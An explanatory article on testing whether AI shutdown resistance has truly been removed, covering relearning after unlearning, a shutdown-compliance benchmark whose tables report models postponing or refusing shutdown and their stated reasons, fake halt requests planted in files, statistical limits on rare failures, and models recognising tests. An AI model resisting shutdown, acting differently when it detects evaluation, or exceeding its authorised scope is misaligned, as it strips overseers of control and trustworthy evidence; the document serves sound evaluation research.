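Researchers usually infer that content was never gone if it returns after very little further training. To judge what counts as "very little", they need a comparison with a model that never learned the content. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) includes this comparison for RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of a topic. After RMU, a model recovered its original performance on the deleted topic within 50 steps of further training. A model that had never seen the relevant documents needed 350, so something that made relearning faster must have survived the unlearning.

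How the control was made can change the result considerably. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also compared RMU with filtering, and found that the unlearned model needed 1.5 times fewer training tokens than a model trained with whole documents filtered out, and 13 times fewer than one trained with only individual tokens removed. The same unlearned model could therefore look almost as ignorant as the first control but far less ignorant than the second.

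Sometimes a deleted fact returns even when the further training doesn't contain it. This is known as *benign relearning*, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated what causes it. They used a model that had learned about 200 fictitious authors and made it forget ten of them. The test was whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then trained the model on one of two harmless sets of questions:

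- questions about the forgotten authors that didn't ask for their names, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
- questions asking for the full names of entirely different authors

In one comparison, training on the questions about other authors' names unexpectedly restored 80% of the forgotten names after 23 steps, while training on the questions about the same people restored none, even after 47. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to what the unlearning had suppressed. Nearly all the forgotten answers began with something like "The full name of the author is", and the unlearning had mostly made the model less likely to produce that opening. When the researchers supplied the opening, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names made the model produce the opening again, and the forgotten names came back with it.

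To fix this, Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many different ways before unlearning, so that the model had no single opening to suppress. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names no longer came back. They also found that models trained to refuse the questions, or to answer that they didn't know, recovered the names faster than models that had gone through unlearning.

The most important comparison for an erasure claim is in an appendix to Yoon and colleagues' paper. They gave the same harmless training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and it never produced any of the names. The training sets therefore didn't contain the answers, so the names that came back in the unlearned model must have been in its weights all along.

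### Why speed means less for shutdown resistance

That inference works because nobody could guess the woman's phone number, or that an author born in Kuwait City in 1956 is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

A model that has never resisted shutdown may need little further training to start. It already has the general knowledge it would need, so the training needn't teach it anything about shutdown. The training only has to slightly raise the value of success or lower the weight on deference in the earlier inequality. A few hundred examples of an agent getting past full disks and expired passwords might do that by accident. If a model that never had the habit starts disabling shutdown scripts after 25 steps of such training, the fact that a supposedly cured model does so after 20 is weak evidence about its training history.

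The table shows how to read some invented results. In each case, testers count the steps of further training before the model gives the number, or tampers with a shutdown script in 20% of runs.

| Content | Model that has supposedly lost it | Model that never had it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 20 steps | Never | The number was still in the weights |
| Shutdown resistance | 20 steps | 400 steps | Training had only held the habit back |
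| Shutdown resistance | 20 steps | 25 steps | Either model could derive it, so the speed is uninformative |
| Shutdown resistance | 400 steps | 25 steps | Training added something that works against resisting |

The result in the last row would be the best one for a developer. It would show that the model had become harder to turn against its operators than a model that had never had the habit, though it wouldn't prove that the habit was gone.

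Tice and colleagues have some evidence that filtering out text about AI doesn't protect a model from later misalignment. They trained their four main models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. None of this was about AI or shutdown, but all four models became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. This is a known effect called *emergent misalignment*, and no model was consistently more resistant to it than the others. Someone who saw the filtered model start with a low misalignment score and then behave worse might conclude that misalignment had been hidden in its weights, but they would have little reason to blame text about AI, because the model had read hardly any.

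However, the researchers compared how misaligned the models became, not how quickly, and the results included advice to steal cars as well as behaviour that served a goal. The experiment makes it plausible that a control model could quickly start resisting shutdown, but does not show that it would.

In another of their experiments, training the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left their rates of misaligned choices roughly unchanged. The improvement from training on text about well-behaved AIs therefore lasted through a fair amount of ordinary training. But this ordinary training didn't encourage the models to resist anything, so the result is little evidence of how they would respond to training on long tasks full of obstacles.

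### Choosing the training data and the control

The result of a retraining test depends heavily on what the model is retrained on. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a small example, using a model edited to remove a secret. Training directly on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, but 50 steps of training on background text about the same field did not, and a model with random weights did no better. A small classifier that read the edited model's internal states still detected the secret's trace perfectly, even though the background-text test alone would suggest that the secret was gone.

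Direct training has the opposite weakness, because an agent trained on examples of disabling shutdown scripts will learn to disable them whether or not it ever had the habit. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes the general point that further training can add the knowledge it is meant to detect.

For shutdown resistance, work on benign relearning suggests that testers would do better to use transcripts that resemble the shutdown scenario but don't involve stopping the agent. In one, a notice might arrive partway through a job, and the agent might read a script, find that it only compresses old log files, and carry on. Training on these transcripts might revive a habit tied to the form of the scenario without giving the model a new reason to resist. If the supposedly cured model starts tampering again and a control model trained on the same transcripts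 doesn't, the habit was probably still there.

The control is harder to find. Yoon and colleagues studied fictitious authors, so they could use a model trained without the ten biographies, but nobody can train a capable model without everything that contributes to shutdown resistance. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is one candidate, but it still chose misaligned options in nearly a third of its answers. Another is a model that has never shown resistance in tests, although the tests may have missed its resistance. The control should be about as good at long jobs as the model being tested, since a weaker one might be slow only because it can't work out how to stop a script.

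Comparing an unlearned model with a control can also lead to opposite conclusions on different kinds of images. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget one type of picture, retrained them briefly on 20 examples and compared them with generators that had never seen that type. Every unlearned generator recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each result came from a single run, so one pair of models is a poor basis for a general claim about an unlearning method.

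Testers can learn more by examining the resistance that returns. Once both the supposedly cured model and the control have started tampering, testers can repeat the scenario with the shutdown scheduled for after the work is finished. If only the supposedly cured model keeps tampering, it has probably recovered an old habit. If both stop, how quickly resistance returned is no reason to think either model had been hiding it.

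## Testing across ordinary tasks and stating how rare failure is

A model that no longer resists shutdown in the scenario its testers studied may still resist during another task. Testers can check whether a phone number is gone from a model by asking for it in every way they can think of. But an agent can reason its way to resistance from almost any unfinished task, and testers can only try a sample of those. They interrupt the agent during many ordinary tasks, count how often it fails to stop, and calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that count. That rate is always above zero, even if the agent stopped every time.

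### Interrupting recorded work

ShutdownMod, the test by Biyani and colleagues, makes such a sample easy to collect by reusing recordings of agents at work. A program cuts a recording short and inserts a shutdown request. The model under test receives the recording up to that point as its own work so far, then responds to the request.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a signature check. Its instructions identify the trusted operator's cryptographic key. If the model asks for a check, a separate controller program reports whether the operator signed the request, and the model then decides how to respond.

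The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs on a command line) and SWE-chat (recordings of real developers working with a coding agent). They used six requests:

- a plain order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production outage that needs the agent's resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- notice that somebody has cancelled the task
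- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, with an order to stop

Each request arrived at ten different points in each task, which makes 63,000 trials, or 3,000 for each model in each collection. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or issued another command for the task:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
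| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Every model failed at least once. Qwen's failure rate was 13 times higher on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, so testing it only on SWE-bench would have greatly underestimated its rate on Terminal-Bench. Failure rates also varied with the point of interruption. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% near the start of a recording to 2.9% near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

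The zeros also depend on the scoring. On Terminal-Bench, only 93.9% of Fable 5's responses counted as stopping. In the other 6.1%, the model neither stopped nor clearly carried on, for instance because the reply was empty or in the wrong format. The researchers counted these responses as neither compliant nor non-compliant.

### What the models gave as their reasons

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave:

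| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Anything else | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

We would expect the first two reasons from a model that derives resistance from its job, and together they account for between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses. Re-derivation may be more or less common than that, because a model's stated reasons don't always match the real cause of its behavior.

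The six requests offer a rough premise test because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. Cancellation produced the lowest non-compliance in all three collections, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%, compared with 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2% for a scheduled shutdown. On Terminal-Bench, models put the task first in 47.7% of their non-compliant responses to a scheduled shutdown, but in 5.3% of those to a cancellation. This fits re-derivation, but the requests also differ in wording and apparent sender, and the overseer's emergency halt also produced low rates even though it left the task unfinished.

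Doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Some of these refusals are less serious than they look. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain orders to stop on SWE-chat, its worst result there. But in nearly half of all the non-compliant responses to that order, almost all of them Qwen's, the model accepted the shutdown in words and then chose the command for postponing it. The agent would still be running, but because it had misused a command rather than because it had put its job first.

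ShutdownMod never gives the model a switch to tamper with, and none of its task commands run. It therefore measures whether a model is willing to stop when asked, and an agent that talked its operator out of asking would get a perfect score. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their authorised scope in pursuit of a task, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

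### Requests the agent can't check

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text, with no way to verify them. They also hid a fake emergency halt in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, so a model that stopped in response was obeying an outsider.

The published comparison overstates how much the signature check helped, because it counted every response except a registered stop as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. The table below applies that stricter count to runs with and without the check. All the figures are for Terminal-Bench.

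| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

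Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the sender. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because the new protocol gave it more ways to misformat its reply.

Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for an outsider. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 fake requests. Qwen obeyed none, but it also ignored or refused 47.5% of the genuine ones. Some of that is reasonable caution, since the genuine requests arrived attached to terminal output, where an attacker might also put one. A developer could lower a model's resistance score just by making it more willing to obey any request, so anyone claiming to have erased resistance should report both how often the model fails to obey genuine requests and how often it obeys fake ones.

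The researchers planted fake requests only in the runs without a signature check, so it isn't clear how well a check would protect a model from them. GPT-5.6 Sol might remain vulnerable, because it verified only 7% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench but stopped for nearly all of them.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails at some unknown rate p, and testers interrupt it in n independent runs. The chance that it passes every run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

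p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model doesn't fail in any of n runs, and n is more than about 30, the approximate upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use this "rule of 3" when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit | Failures this allows in a million shutdowns |
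|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. The limits are for a million sessions in which someone tries to shut the agent down every time. If that happens in only one session in 100, a million sessions contain 10,000 shutdown attempts, and a limit of 0.3% allows up to 30 failures.

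The 500 clean runs that Google DeepMind's team got from o3 are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, and they cover only the scenario that the team repeated. A different task or request can change the rate greatly. In one run without a signature check, Fable 5 obeyed a plain order to stop in all 50 SWE-bench tasks. On Terminal-Bench, also without the check, it failed to stop after 70% of 50 token-budget warnings.

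### Sixty answers about the same task

The formula assumes that each run gives new information. In ShutdownMod, each model gave 60 responses on each task (six requests at ten points), and if something about a task makes a model carry on, it may do so in many of the 60. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, gives as

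1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of responses per task and ρ measures how strongly they go together, from 0 (no more alike than responses on different tasks) to 1 (all the same). Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives a rough number of independent ones. For 3,000 clean responses on 50 tasks:

| ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
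| 0.2 | 234 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

In the last row, the model either always resists on a task or never does, so the testers have only 50 independent observations. This is the worst case, but some clustering is common. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

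ShutdownMod's results suggest that ρ varies a good deal between models. DeepSeek's 3.6% failure rate on SWE-bench has a 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.2%, which is about three and a half times as wide as it would be with 3,000 independent responses and corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. Kimi's failures on the same collection show no sign of clustering. If a model hasn't failed at all, ρ can't be estimated from its results, so a cautious tester should assume the worst case and quote an upper limit near 6%.

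The published intervals don't do this. They come from repeatedly redrawing 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the sample, so if none of the original tasks contains a failure, no redrawn sample will either. Fable 5's interval on Terminal-Bench is therefore 0% to 0%, and Biyani and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the risk is zero.

Using more tasks and fewer repeats would fix this. One interruption on each of 1,000 unrelated tasks supports a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, while the 3,000 repeated responses may support only 6%. The tasks have to be unrelated, and even some of the 50 SWE-chat sessions may not be, since they came from 42 code repositories.

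### Stopping at a good moment

The limit is also valid only if the testers fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose a model resists in one of every 200 runs on average. It has an 8% chance of getting through a batch of 500 without resisting, so a developer who runs ten batches has a 57% chance of getting at least one clean batch. If the developer reports only that batch, a limit of 0.6% looks justified even though the ten batches together don't support it.

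*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance that the next run will contain a *kind* of failure that hasn't appeared before. This matters because an agent can avoid shutdown in many ways, and testers may have seen only some of them. The limit stays valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they decide to stop. The method needs test tasks that resemble those the agent will get in use, or a known difference between the two that testers can correct for.

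Replaying real usage is one way to get such tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Over 60 comparisons, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is encouraging, but the correlation could be just as high if the simulated rates were all too low by the same factor. A company relying on them would then rank the kinds of misbehaviour correctly but plan for too few failures.

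### Failures too rare to see

Showing that a model resists shutdown in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs without any resistance, which may be too expensive if each run is a day-long job. There are two ways to learn more from fewer runs.

One way to measure rare failures is to estimate how likely the model is to fail on each task, rather than just recording whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They took the ten highest probabilities, transformed each one as −log(−log p), and found that these values rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to predict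 the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on dangerous instructions.

To test for shutdown resistance, testers could run each task hundreds of times to find the tasks where an agent tampers with the shutdown script in, say, one run in 300. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided such repeated runs by reading the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model. This is harder with an agent that may reason for pages before tampering.

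The other method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into more common steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes it as multiplying conditional probabilities from intermediate states. Suppose an agent writes in 2% of runs that disabling the script would save its job. Testers continue each of those runs many times from that point and find that the agent tampers in 1% of the continuations. The estimated rate along that route is 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. The estimate leaves out runs in which the agent tampers without first writing down the thought.

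### Models that recognise the test

These limits all hold only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model resists only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects 80% of the test runs. Only 200 of a thousand clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it detects every test, no number of clean runs is evidence of how it behaves in use.

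Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 89%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to the rate at which models recognize ordinary tests, where nobody asks them to.

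Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always mention its suspicions, so searching the written reasoning for the word "test" would miss some cases.

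SWE-chat was partly an attempt to make a shutdown test harder to recognise. Two outside models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, from 0 to 1. The SWE-chat recordings averaged 0.43 before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it, while both benchmarks scored above 0.9 throughout. Real transcripts from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the raters found the finished SWE-chat tests about as natural as real work. But the rise from 0.43 to 0.79 shows that a signed shutdown request is a strong clue that a transcript is a test, and the models under test may have detected cues that the raters missed.

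Testers can at least publish such scores alongside their limits and check whether failures are more common in the runs that look least like tests. Sometimes they may have to withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

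### Wording the claim

A developer with good evidence could replace "we removed its resistance to shutdown" with something like this, for an imaginary Model X:

> Model X 3.1 prevents, delays or evades fewer than 0.3% of verified shutdowns (95% confidence) when a user asks it to fix bugs or add features. This limit applies to jobs of up to eight hours, with our standard instructions, command-line access and up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per step. We interrupted the model once on each of 1,000 different jobs chosen at random from customers' work, and it stopped every time. Each job was unfinished, and the model could have blocked the shutdown by editing a script.

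This is a claim about behaviour within a stated range, and it leaves open whether the model has a stored habit that those jobs never triggered. One failure in use wouldn't refute it, since the limit allows up to three in every 1,000 shutdowns. Any of the following would void it:

- The developer trains the model further, or changes its standing instructions or tools.
- A customer raises the reasoning limit, or gives the model another kind of goal, such as keeping a website online.
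- Operators send shutdown requests that the model can't verify.
- The agent reads arguments for staying on, and the testers never tried any.
- Many of the 1,000 jobs come from the same few projects, or the model saw them in training.
- The developer ran several batches and reported only the clean one.
- The model recognised the tests, and resists more often when it believes the work is real.
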